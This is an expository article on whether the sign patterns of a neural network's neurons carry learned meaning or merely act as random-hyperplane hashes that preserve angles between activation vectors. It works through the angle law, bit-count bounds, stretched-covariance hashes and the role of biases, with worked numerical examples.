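# Neuron sign patterns as random-hyperplane hashes

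## Sign codes and the two readings of them

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an answer, such as the label "cat". It consists of layers of many small units called neurons, each of which computes one number for a given input. The input's sign code is a string of bits, one per neuron, with a 1 if the neuron's number is positive and a 0 otherwise.

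The code discards a lot of information, since a neuron barely above zero gets the same bit as one far above it. Even so, He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that images of the same class tend to get similar codes. Some researchers take such findings as a sign that the bits carry meaning the network has learned.

On a more deflating reading, similar codes within a class show only that the inputs of that class already pointed in similar directions. Computer scientists have long compressed vectors (lists of numbers, pictured as arrows from a common origin) by drawing flat boundaries at random and recording which side of each one a vector lies on. This technique, called random-hyperplane hashing or SimHash, roughly preserves the angles between vectors without any training. If a layer of neurons behaves like a set of random boundaries, it would likewise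 give similar codes to inputs that point in similar directions.

### What a neuron's sign records

A neuron receives a vector h, multiplies each of its entries by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias b. The result is the neuron's preactivation:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The neuron then applies a fixed activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. The best-known activation function, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers fit a set of labelled examples. In an untrained network, the weights and biases still have their starting values, and the weights are usually random.

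The points where z is zero form a flat boundary, the neuron's threshold. This boundary is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane in general. The weights set its orientation and the bias shifts it, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. The sign of z shows which side of the boundary the input is on.

Take a layer of three neurons that receives two numbers, x and y, and give it three inputs, A, B and C.

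| Neuron | Preactivation | A = (3, 1) | B = (4, 2) | C = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − y | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | x + y − 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | y − 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sign code | | 110 | 111 | 011 |

The Hamming fraction of two codes is the share of bits in which they differ. A and B differ only in the third bit, so their Hamming fraction is 1/3. B and C differ only in the first bit, so theirs is also 1/3. A and C differ in the first and third bits, so theirs is 2/3. Neuron 2 is positive for all three inputs, so the second bit does not distinguish them.

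The three boundary lines cut the plane into seven regions, each with its own code. The eighth combination, 101, never occurs, because y would have to be above 1.5 and x larger than y, but their sum could be at most 2. In a ReLU network, the code of all the neurons together also determines the calculation, because the network applies the same linear formula to every input in a region. Theorists were therefore interested in these codes well before anyone asked whether the bits had meaning, which is also why the codes have so many names. These include "neural code" and "activation pattern" (He and colleagues), "spline code" (Black and colleagues), and "gate pattern" (other authors). The term "sign code" comes from *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

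Many newer networks use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and the sign code still works for them. GELU and SiLU both multiply z by a positive factor that depends on z, and tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero, so all three give a negative output for a negative preactivation. At z = −1, GELU returns about −0.16, SiLU about −0.27 and tanh about −0.76. ReLU returns 0 there, which gives the same code because zero counts as "not positive". Göring and colleagues call such functions sign-preserving. Softplus is not sign-preserving, since its output is always positive, but one can still read the sign from the preactivation. With squaring, the preactivation also has a sign, but z and −z give the same output, so the sign doesn't reach the next layer.

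Some architectures also require a choice of which numbers to take the signs of. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, each block adds its result to a running total and passes that total on. Göring and colleagues take the signs of the total, to which no activation function applies, so each bit records only whether one coordinate is positive or negative.

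### Angles, neighbours and probes

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results) divided by the product of their lengths. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A and B have a cosine similarity of 14/√200, or about 0.99, which is an angle of 8°. The angle between B and C is 45°, and the angle between A and C is 53°.

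The sign codes follow these angles only crudely. They put the widest pair, A and C, furthest apart, but they put B exactly as far from A as from C, although one of those angles is more than five times the other. More bits would help. A boundary drawn at random through the origin separates two vectors at angle θ with probability θ/π, so on average the fraction of bits that differ is exactly θ/π. *Structured-Condensed Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2026) uses this classical result, which we call the angle law, to justify replacing real-valued vectors with bits. Göring and colleagues also rely on it to compress very long sign codes into 2,048 bits.

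This need not hold for real neurons. Doubling A to (6, 2) leaves its angle to every other vector unchanged, but it raises neuron 3's preactivation from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the code from 110 to 111. A nonzero bias moves a neuron's boundary off the origin, so the neuron's sign can depend on a vector's length as well as its direction. Biases are therefore one reason sign codes can fail to reflect angles.

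Researchers mostly use two tools to test whether codes contain class information. One is nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new input by a vote among the k training examples closest to it. Sign-kNN is the version that measures closeness by the Hamming fraction between sign codes. It ignores the size of activations, so its accuracy comes only from the signs of the layer under test and the labels of the training examples.

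The other tool is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. A probe is usually linear: for each possible label, it computes a weighted sum of the activations, or of the bits in a sign code, and then compares the totals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that high accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. They also advise researchers to run the same probe on random representations, to measure how accurate it can be without learned features. This advice is especially relevant to sign codes because a random-hyperplane hash is itself a random representation that preserves angles.

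### What the readings claim

Sign-kNN on a trained image classifier beats chance, so nobody disputes that sign codes contain class information. The disagreement is about where that information comes from.

On the semantic reading, training places neurons' thresholds at meaningful boundaries, so their signs carry class information that the same number of random hyperplanes would not. The number must match because a thousand random bits describe a set of angles better than ten do. Black and colleagues stated the idea most clearly, predicting that networks will learn to put more boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. They expected this because, when two concepts occupy overlapping directions, an input containing one partly activates neurons that serve the other, and a well-placed threshold can suppress that activation.

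The deflationary reading has a weak form and a strong form. Both refer to angles, and the weak form refers to angles between continuous activations, the real-valued vectors in a layer before they are reduced to signs.

In the weak form of the hash reading, signs carry no class information beyond what is already in the angles between the continuous activations. Those angles may themselves be an impressive product of training.

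In the strong form of the random-hyperplane reading, the class structure requires no training, because the angles between raw inputs already supply it. For example, two photographs of the same digit might be separated by a small angle when treated as lists of pixel values, and almost any set of boundaries would then give them similar codes.

One of these forms can be true when the other is false. For example, let the inputs be points in a plane, with one class on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 3, both centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (3, 0) lie in the same direction but belong to different classes, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie in opposite directions but belong to the same class. The angle between two raw inputs therefore doesn't indicate whether they share a class, so the strong form is false in this case.

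Suppose a network trained on the task learns, in its early layers, to measure how far a point lies from the centre. In the vectors that reach the last hidden layer, just before the output, two inputs of the same class are then at most 9° apart, and two inputs of different classes are 90° apart. Suppose also that this layer has 100 neurons whose hyperplanes pass through the origin with no preferred orientation. By the angle law, about 50 of the 100 bits will differ between two inputs of different classes, and at most about 5 between two inputs of the same class. Sign-kNN would make almost no mistakes, but 100 new random hyperplanes would work just as well. The weak form is therefore true, since the signs only reflect the angles that the network learned.

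The semantic reading is right about that layer only if its signs separate the classes better than a fresh draw of random hyperplanes would. Suppose 80 of the 100 bits differed between classes, and still no more than 5 differed within a class. Random hyperplanes would almost never produce that result with the classes 90° apart. The neurons' hyperplanes would have to be concentrated in the gap between the classes, which is what "placing thresholds at meaningful boundaries" means geometrically.

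Concentric circles are an extreme case. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) mentions concentric spheres as an exception to its own argument and calls such cases rare in real signals. Its general position is that random weights are enough when angles already separate the classes clearly, and that training helps when they do so only partly. This falls between the two deflationary forms. The paper conjectures that one role of training is to favour certain angles over others. Someone who accepts this can give up the strong form for hard datasets and keep the weak form everywhere.

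A comparison between a trained and an untrained network therefore cannot settle the argument alone. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) reduced neurons in the language model GPT-2 Small to on-off bits, with a cut-off slightly above zero, and called the resulting patterns semantically coherent. Balogh attributed their structure to the learned weights, partly because a copy of the model with random weights did not show it. That control is good evidence that the structure needs training, but it is not evidence against the weak form, because training changes the angles as well as the thresholds.

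Comparing signs with magnitudes does not settle which reading is right either. Göring and colleagues found that sign-kNN matches the whole network's accuracy when the network is deep and wide enough, and they suggest that the sign code may be the "natural unit of analysis" for such networks. But a random-hyperplane hash also discards every magnitude and keeps the angles. If the angles separate the classes well, sign-kNN should succeed whether or not any single threshold is meaningful.

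The two readings are hard to tell apart, partly because they usually predict much the same thing. Black and colleagues concede that vectors with similar codes usually have high cosine similarity too. The predictions differ only where codes and angles disagree, or where a neuron's hyperplane does better than a random one would.

### Why the source of the information matters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. They have to choose which parts of the network to treat as units of meaning, and single neurons are the obvious candidates. If training puts each neuron's threshold at a meaningful boundary, then it makes sense to read a sign code bit by bit, since one bit might indicate fur and another wheels.

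If the code only copies angles, class clusters in it cannot be evidence about what any one bit means. Replacing the 100 neurons in the circle example with 100 new random hyperplanes changes the boundary that every bit marks, so any meaning someone had attached to bit 17 is lost. Yet the Hamming fractions hardly change, and the two classes stay as far apart as before.

In that case the angles would be the better thing to study. This fits the popular view that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, with no special role for individual neurons. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review this view in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and find many supporting examples and some clear exceptions, such as days of the week, which certain language models arrange in a circle.

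Interest in single neurons has revived. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's neurons are its legible building blocks. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes them as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. According to a partly critical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, Cammarata treats the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these half-neurons have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to a model's output. They found that these neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

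This work examines individual neurons, so the deflationary reading does not refute it. A neuron may have a clear function even in a layer whose sign codes as a whole separate the classes no better than random hyperplanes would.

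## How random hyperplanes turn angles into differing bits

A hash function converts an item of any size, such as a web page, into a short code. Programmers usually want different items to get different codes, but locality-sensitive hashing often gives similar items the same code, so that a computer can find near-duplicates by comparing codes instead of whole items.

Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, defines the idea in terms of chance. Take a family of hash functions and a rule for picking one of them, h, at random. The scheme is locality-sensitive for a similarity measure sim(x, y), which runs from 0 to 1, if every pair of items satisfies

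P[h(x) = h(y)] = sim(x, y)

An early example is a scheme that Broder and colleagues developed to remove near-duplicate documents from the AltaVista search engine's index. It treats a document as a set of features. If two documents have 100 distinct features between them and share 80, a random function from the family gives both the same value with probability 0.8. Applying a few hundred such functions to each document and counting the matches gives an estimate of the overlap without rereading either document. Indyk and Motwani, who introduced locality-sensitive hashing, used a looser definition, which requires only that the match probability be at least some threshold for similar pairs and at most some lower threshold for dissimilar pairs. Charikar's definition is more useful for sign codes because it sets the match probability equal to the pair's similarity.

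Some similarity measures have no family of hash functions whose probability of matching equals the similarity. Charikar proves that such a family can exist only if 1 − sim obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. This is because if x and z have different hash values, y must differ from at least one of them. Cosine similarity violates this inequality. For three vectors at 0°, 45° and 90° in a plane, 1 minus the cosine is 0.29 for each of the two 45° steps but 1 for the whole 90°. So no family of hash functions can match with a probability equal to the cosine. Random hyperplanes measure the angle instead, which satisfies the inequality. In this example, the two 45° angles add up to exactly 90°.

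### Deriving the angle law

Each function in a random-hyperplane hash produces one bit and is defined by a random vector r, whose coordinates are independent samples from a normal distribution with mean zero. The bit for an input u is 1 if the dot product r·u is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. As with a neuron, the boundary lies where this product is zero, and r is perpendicular to that boundary.

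The angle law gives the probability that r assigns different bits to two inputs, u and v, separated by an angle θ. Its proof has three steps.

We can first reduce the problem to two dimensions, because u and v lie in a single plane through the origin, however many entries they have. We can split r into a part r′ in that plane and a remainder perpendicular to it. The remainder has a dot product of zero with both inputs, so r·u = r′·u and r·v = r′·v, and the two bits depend only on r′.

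Second, r′ is equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. When the coordinates of r are normal with variance 1, its probability density is proportional to exp(−|r|²/2), which depends only on the length of r, so all directions are equally likely. This is why the recipe uses normal coordinates. If the coordinates were uniform between −1 and 1, r would point towards the corners of a cube more often than towards its faces, and the law would fail for some pairs.

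The third step is to measure arcs on a circle, where u is at 0°, v is at θ, and r′ points in direction φ.

- The bit for u is 1 when φ is between −90° and 90°.
- The bit for v is 1 when φ is between θ − 90° and θ + 90°.
- Only u's bit is 1 when φ is between −90° and θ − 90°.
- Only v's bit is 1 when φ is between 90° and θ + 90°.

The last two arcs are each θ wide, so the bits differ on 2θ out of the full circle. With θ in radians:

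P[bits differ] = 2θ/2π = θ/π

If the angle is 60°, for example, the arcs run from −90° to −30° and from 90° to 150°. Together they cover 120° of 360°, so the probability that the bits differ is 1/3. This probability is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1/2 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. Under Charikar's definition, the hash is locality-sensitive for the similarity 1 − θ/π.

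This argument became well known through a problem unrelated to hashing, that of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible. No efficient method is known for finding the best division in general. In *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), Goemans and Williamson first solved an easier problem, in which each point gets a unit vector instead of a group, and points with heavy links between them tend to get vectors that lie far apart. They then drew a random hyperplane through the origin and split the points into groups by which side their vectors fell on. A link whose ends have vectors at angle θ crosses the division with probability θ/π, and from this they proved that the expected weight is at least 0.878 times the best possible. The best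 previous guarantee, from 1976, was one half.

Goemans and Williamson proved the law directly on the sphere. The normal vectors that give u a positive sign and v a negative one fill a wedge of angle θ, shaped like an orange segment, which covers θ/2π of the sphere. An equal wedge gives the opposite signs. The proof that projects onto a plane follows Choromanska, Choromanski and colleagues (2015), in *Binary embeddings with structured hashed projections*. Charikar recognized that the hyperplane step is itself a hash function that works on any collection of vectors, and that its one-bit outputs are easy to join into a longer code.

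### How many bits a good estimate takes

A single bit reveals very little about an angle. With m independent hyperplanes, the number of differing bits behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, where heads has probability p = θ/π. The Hamming fraction then has mean p and standard deviation

√(p(1 − p)/m)

At 60° and 64 bits, the standard deviation of the fraction of differing bits is 0.059. Multiplying by 180° turns this into an error of about 11° in the estimated angle. The error halves to about 5° with 256 bits and halves again with 1,024.

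Estimates of small angles have smaller errors in degrees but larger errors relative to the angle. Two inputs 5° apart differ in 7 of 256 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. That is precise enough to show that the inputs are close, but not to tell reliably which of two near-duplicates is closer.

The mean doesn't require independent hyperplanes. Choromanska and colleagues studied hashes in which each row of random numbers is the previous row shifted by one place, and the expected Hamming fraction was still exactly θ/π. Dependence can change the spread, however. In the extreme case, 100 copies of one hyperplane give the right average over repeated draws but no more information than a single bit.

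The standard deviation describes a typical error. For a guarantee about large errors, one can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. If H is the Hamming fraction and δ the largest error one is willing to accept, then

P[|H − θ/π| > δ] ≤ 2 exp(−2δ²m)

Suppose we accept an error of 0.05, or 9°, and want to exceed it at most 1% of the time. Solving for m gives 1,060 bits. Halving the error takes four times as many bits. The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every angle. At 60°, the error with 1,060 bits would exceed 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates in the vectors, so 1,060 bits work equally well for vectors with 50 entries and vectors with 50,000.

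### Guarantees for every pair at once

Hoeffding's inequality covers one pair, chosen before the hyperplanes are drawn. But sign-kNN compares an input with a whole training set, and a claim about class clusters concerns all the pairs in a dataset. The more pairs there are, the more likely some pair is to get a misleading distance by chance.

For a finite set, adding up the failure probabilities of all the pairs bounds the chance that any pair fails. A set of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs. About 4,600 bits are enough to keep the chance that any pair's error exceeds 0.05 under 1%, a little over four times as many as for one pair. For a million inputs, the figure rises only to about 6,450. Oymak and Recht (2015) state the general rule in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Binary Embeddings of Arbitrary Sets* that, for N points, a number of bits proportional to log N/δ² is sufficient. Dirksen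 and Strachan (2025) report in *A resolution of the Gaussian hyperplane tessellation conjecture on the sphere* that other researchers have shown this rate of growth is also necessary.

This counting argument fails for an infinite set, such as all the inputs a network could receive. Checking a fine grid of representative points is not enough, because the Hamming fraction can jump between neighbouring points. If a hyperplane passes between two inputs, their bits for that hyperplane differ no matter how close together the inputs are.

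Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, solved this with what they call a soft Hamming distance. Its strict version counts a hyperplane only if the two points lie on opposite sides of it, each at least a certain margin away. A lenient version also counts hyperplanes that nearly separate the points. When the points move slightly, the ordinary count stays between a strict count and a lenient one, so the proof can be extended from the grid to all the points in between.

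Their theorem concerns a set K of vectors of length 1. The hyperplanes cut K into cells, and each cell has its own sign code. Plan and Vershynin call the arrangement a δ-uniform tessellation if the Hamming fraction is within δ of θ/π for every pair in K at the same time. They prove that m random hyperplanes achieve this, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−cδ²m), whenever

m ≥ Cδ⁻⁶w(K)²

Here C and c are fixed constants, and w(K) is the Gaussian mean width of the set K. Two inputs with identical codes must therefore be within δ × 180° of each other.

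The Gaussian mean width of K is an average over many random vectors with independent standard normal coordinates. Each vector contributes the largest absolute value of its dot products with the members of K. The width is large when K has members pointing in many unrelated directions, because some member will then line up fairly well with almost any random vector.

The square of the width works as an effective dimension. For the full sphere in n dimensions it is about n, while for N separate points it is at most proportional to log N. Highly structured sets can have a far smaller effective dimension than the space around them. For example, the set of unit vectors with 10,000 entries, at most 10 of them nonzero, has a squared width of the order of 10 × log(1,000), or about 70, instead of 10,000. So the number of hyperplanes needed depends on how varied the inputs are, and having many coordinates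 does not by itself increase it.

The factor δ⁻⁶ is much less attractive, since halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of hyperplanes by 64. Plan and Vershynin had not tried to optimize it and conjectured that it could be reduced to δ⁻². Oymak and Recht improved the factor to δ⁻⁴ for arbitrary sets and δ⁻² for subspaces. Dirksen and Strachan later showed that δ⁻² is not always enough for hyperplanes with normally distributed directions, by constructing sets that require a number of hyperplanes proportional to δ⁻³w(K)².

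An actual dataset is finite, so the log N/δ² rule applies to its sign codes and the dispute over exponents makes no difference. The dispute matters for guarantees about every possible input, which researchers do make for neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* applies tessellation results to the layers of untrained networks. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, use the same kind of mathematics to bound how sharply a random network's output can change when its input moves. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, instead treat random training examples as the hyperplanes and the neurons' weight vectors as the points. The theorem then helps them show that any two different neurons respond to noticeably different sets of examples.

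### An example with two classes

Suppose any two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if they belong to the same class and 0.1 if they belong to different classes. The angles between them are then 60° and 84.3°. By the angle law, the expected Hamming fractions are 0.333 and 0.468.

Take an input x, one other member of its class, and one member of a different class. The hash gets the order wrong if the member of the different class has the smaller Hamming fraction from x. With 64 bits the two fractions are 0.135 apart on average. If we treat them as independent, their difference has a standard deviation of

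√((0.222 + 0.249)/64) = 0.086

where 0.222 and 0.249 are the values of p(1 − p) for the two pairs. The average gap is thus 1.57 standard deviations, and a normal distribution falls that far below its mean about 6% of the time. With 256 bits the gap is 3.14 standard deviations.

| Bits | Expected differing bits, same class | Expected differing bits, different class | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
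| 16 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 22% |
| 64 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 6% |
| 256 | 85.3 | 119.8 | 0.1% |

The two fractions are not independent, because both involve x and use the same hyperplanes. We can correct for this by applying the angle law to the third pair, the two inputs being compared with x. They belong to different classes, so they are 84.3° apart, and one hyperplane in six therefore separates x from both. This overlap makes the two fractions rise and fall together slightly, which makes the comparison a little more reliable. The chance of the wrong order drops from 5.8% to 5.4% with 64 bits and from 0.08% to 0.07% with 256, so treating the fractions as independent was harmless here.

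A moderate difference in angle can produce near-perfect separation in a long sign code. Two inputs from the same class, with a cosine similarity of only 0.5, differ in each bit with probability 33%, compared with 47% for two inputs from different classes. This small difference accumulates over many bits. With 256 random bits, the same-class pair has fewer differing bits than the different-class pair more than 999 times out of 1,000, even though nobody designed the hyperplanes to separate the classes.

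The example is easier than real data because every pair of the same type has the same angle. In practice the angles vary, and some inputs are closer to a member of another class than to a member of their own. Adding bits can't fix this, because it only reduces the sampling error. The code then matches the order of the angles more accurately, including where that order disagrees with the labels.

### What the hash leaves out

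The hash discards a vector's length, because making u ten times longer makes r·u ten times larger without changing its sign. The hash therefore cannot separate the two concentric circles described earlier, however many bits it uses.

Moving the hyperplanes off the origin makes the hash sensitive to length as well as angle. Dirksen, Mendelson and Stollenwerk (2022), in *Sharp estimates on random hyperplane tessellations*, give each hyperplane a random shift, drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. With enough hyperplanes and a large enough λ, the fraction that separates two points becomes nearly proportional to the straight-line distance between them. λ must be at least comparable to the length of the longest vector in the set. If it is much smaller, the hash can fail to reflect the distance between two points that lie in the same direction. A trained network's biases also act as shifts, but they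 need not be random or of a suitable size.

Without shifts, the code can reflect only the angles between vectors, both for single pairs and for whole datasets. The random normal vectors favour no direction, so two datasets with the same angles between their members have the same probabilities for every possible arrangement of codes, whether the data came from photographs, a trained network or a random number generator.

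The derivation uses only two vectors and a random third, with no labels or learning, so shuffling every label in a dataset would not change the codes. Similar codes for two photographs of cats indicate a small angle between their vectors, which could be due to a shared dark background as easily as to the cats.

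## When a layer's neurons behave like random hyperplanes

The angle law assumes that the hyperplanes all pass through the origin and are drawn independently, with no direction favoured. A trained layer violates each of these assumptions to some extent. Most violations only change which angle the code records, so the code is still a hash. A few can add information to the bits that no angle contains, and the semantic reading requires violations of this kind.

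### The layer's input and its preactivation vector

The neurons' hyperplanes cut the space of the layer's inputs, h, where Göring and colleagues place them. In the space of the layer's preactivation vectors, z, the boundaries are the coordinate hyperplanes. For example, bit 5 changes where the fifth entry of z crosses zero.

An input and its preactivation vector have the same sign code, but the angle between two inputs can differ from the angle between their preactivation vectors. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, A and B are 8° apart as inputs and 25° apart as preactivation vectors.

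If the weights are random with no favoured direction and the biases are zero, the angle law applies to h. It need not apply to z, because the coordinate axes are fixed. Suppose a layer of four neurons gives two inputs the preactivation vectors (10, 1, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1, −1). These are about 20° apart, so the law would predict that 11% of the bits differ, but 75% do.

The law does cover z when the preactivations behave like Gaussian draws. For a given pair of inputs, we can plot each neuron as a dot, with its preactivation for one input on the horizontal axis and for the other on the vertical axis. The bits differ for the dots in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. If the dots look like draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with correlation ρ, the expected share in those quadrants is arccos(ρ)/π. This is the angle law again, because r·u and r·v from the earlier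 derivation are a Gaussian pair of this kind. With many neurons, ρ is close to the cosine similarity of the two preactivation vectors.

Rotating z at random before taking signs also makes the law hold. Each new coordinate is then the dot product of z with a random direction, so the signs form an ordinary random-hyperplane hash of z. However, the bits no longer correspond to individual neurons.

Theorists often assume that preactivations in untrained networks are Gaussian. In *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, Wolinski and Arbel (2022) point out that this assumption is sound for infinitely wide layers but that both theory and experiments challenge it for finite ones. Finite width is less of a problem for sign codes than this suggests, because if we hold the earlier layers fixed and draw one layer's weights from a Gaussian, its preactivations for any two inputs are exactly jointly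 Gaussian, however few neurons it has, though this is no longer guaranteed after training.

Some language models resemble the four-neuron example. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens (words or word fragments). A rogue dimension can determine most of the angle while contributing only one bit to the sign pattern.

Positive rescaling doesn't change a neuron's sign. Multiplying one neuron's weights and bias by 100 can change every angle between preactivation vectors, but the sign code stays the same. Anyone comparing a sign code with preactivation angles should therefore put the neurons on a common scale first. Otherwise, the code may beat a random hash of the preactivation vector z only because a few very large coordinates dominate the hash. That would look like evidence for the semantic reading even though no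 threshold has moved.

Acevedo, Rodriguez and Laio (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of semantic correlations in big data*, reduced a language model's activations to their signs and found roughly the same local neighbourhoods as with the full-precision values.

### Hashing a stretched space

Suppose that a layer's weight vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. This matrix records how much the weights vary in each direction. If Σ is the identity matrix, no direction is favoured and the ordinary law applies. For any other Σ we can find a matrix G with Σ = GᵀG and generate each weight vector as w = Gᵀr, where r has independent standard normal coordinates. Then

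w·x = (Gᵀr)·x = r·(Gx)

The neuron gives x the same bit that the random vector r gives Gx. The whole layer is therefore an ordinary random-hyperplane hash of stretched inputs, and the angle law holds for the angle between Gx and Gy:

P[bits differ] = θ/π, where cos θ = xᵀΣy / √(xᵀΣx · yᵀΣy)

Jain, Kulis and Grauman deliberately built such a hash in *Fast Image Search for Learned Metrics*. They learned a matrix from pairs of images marked as similar or dissimilar and used it to bias the random hyperplanes, so that a search engine could find similar images by their codes. The labels influence every bit, but only through the matrix, and once it is fixed, each hyperplane is still drawn at random. The survey *Learning to Hash for Indexing Big Data* (2015) calls this approach metric-learning-based hashing.

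A two-dimensional example shows how large the matrix's effect can be. Let the class depend on whether the horizontal coordinate is positive, and take the inputs P = (1, 2), Q = (1, −2) and R = (−1, 2), so that P and Q share a class and R is in the other. Let Σ have variance 16 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. G then multiplies horizontal coordinates by 4, which moves the inputs to (4, 2), (4, −2) and (−4, 2).

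| Pair | Angle before stretching | Expected share of differing bits | Angle after stretching | Expected share of differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q, same class | 127° | 70% | 53° | 30% |
| P and R, different classes | 53° | 30% | 127° | 70% |

The stretch reverses the order. Most weight vectors are now nearly horizontal, so most boundaries are nearly vertical and run between the classes. The individual boundaries are still random, and a fresh draw with the same Σ would work equally well.

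In a wide layer, the stretched angle is also close to the angle between the preactivation vectors z(x) and z(y). Without biases, their dot product is the sum of (w·x)(w·y) over all neurons, and each term is xᵀΣy on average. The preactivation angle therefore includes any stretch learned during training, unlike the input angle.

This refines a test from the first section, in which 80 of 100 bits differed between classes whose vectors were 90° apart as they entered the layer. Stretching the inputs along one axis could produce that result. If the two classes lie 45° to either side of the vertical axis, multiplying horizontal coordinates by 3.1 puts them 144° apart, and random hyperplanes then separate them in 80% of the bits. Such a layer separates the classes in more bits than hyperplanes with no favoured direction would, but it doesn't contradict the weak form, because the share of bits that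 differ is still what the preactivation angle predicts. A layer would contradict the weak form only if it separated the classes in more bits than random hyperplanes with the same covariance.

### How closely trained weights fit this model

In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), Guth, Ménard and colleagues tested whether trained weights look like Gaussian draws with a learned covariance. They trained 50 image classifiers with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The filters that combine neighbouring pixels were fixed wavelets, so training changed only the weights that mix channels (the parallel feature maps within a layer).

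Along the main directions of the covariance, the weights followed a roughly normal distribution. After the researchers divided out the covariance, the remainder looked much like random noise. Only 2%, 4% and 8% of the eigenvalues in layers 2, 4 and 6 fell outside the range that pure noise would produce. Training had mostly amplified the weights along certain directions and left the neurons in the same positions relative to one another, so one could practically recover the random starting weights from the trained ones.

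Guth and colleagues then drew new weights with the same covariances. In the widest version, the new network classified 85% of test images correctly, or 89% after they retrained its final classifier, compared with 92% for the original. Most comparable methods without learned features score below 83%, although one reaches 90%. They conclude that in large enough networks of this kind, the relevant information is in the covariances rather than in individual neurons.

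This is the best evidence that a trained layer can remain a hash. It is indirect, because the experiments measured accuracy instead of sign codes and used an activation function unlike ReLU. But the signs of preactivations don't depend on the activation function that follows, so if the weights are Gaussian draws, the covariance-weighted law applies to those signs.

The strong form also has a little support. The directions in which a layer's inputs varied most nearly matched the main directions of the learned covariance, especially in the early layers. Much of the stretch could therefore have come from the images without the labels.

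### Biases

A random bias acts like one more random weight. If the weights have variance 1 and the bias has variance s², the bias has the same effect as giving every input an extra coordinate with the constant value s. The angle law then applies to the extended inputs:

cos θ = (x·y + s²) / √((|x|² + s²)(|y|² + s²))

In the two concentric circles, the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) belonged to different classes but lay in the same direction. With s = 1, the angle between them grows from 0° to 27°, so about 15% of their bits now differ. The opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which share a class, move from 180° apart to 90°. That is still much further apart than the pair from different classes, so random biases alone don't group the points by class.

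Random biases hardly matter for inputs much longer than s. Dirksen and colleagues use this in their proofs about random ReLU networks, where a network with biases is close to the same network without them if the input is long enough. The length their proofs require grows exponentially with the number of layers.

A neuron with a large fixed bias adds almost nothing to a Hamming fraction, because its bit is the same for nearly all inputs. If the bias is three times the typical size of w·x, the bit is 1 for about 99.9% of inputs, and two random inputs differ in it less than 0.3% of the time.

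Balogh found less extreme cases in GPT-2 Small, where one neuron was on for 78% of tokens and another for 11%. Two random tokens would differ in the first neuron's bit 34% of the time and in the second's 20%, compared with 50% for a balanced bit. Balogh selected both neurons for their unusual behaviour, so they may not be typical of the layer. A lopsided bit doesn't show by itself whether a neuron behaves like a random hyperplane, because its threshold may mark something rare and meaningful or may just lie at the edge of the data.

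Well-chosen biases can separate the inner circle from the outer one, which no hash of angles can do. Suppose a layer has many neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in all directions, and every bias is −2. A neuron is then on only if the input extends more than 2 units in the direction of its weight vector. Every point on the inner circle gets a code of all zeros, while every point on the outer circle switches on 27% of the neurons.

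| Pair | Angle between preactivation vectors | Share of bits the angle law predicts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0), same class | 39° | 22% | 0% |
| (1, 0) and (3, 0), different classes | 27° | 15% | 27% |

Here the right pair is closer by sign pattern, even though the wrong pair is closer by angle. The weak form is false for this layer because the biases have placed the thresholds between the two classes.

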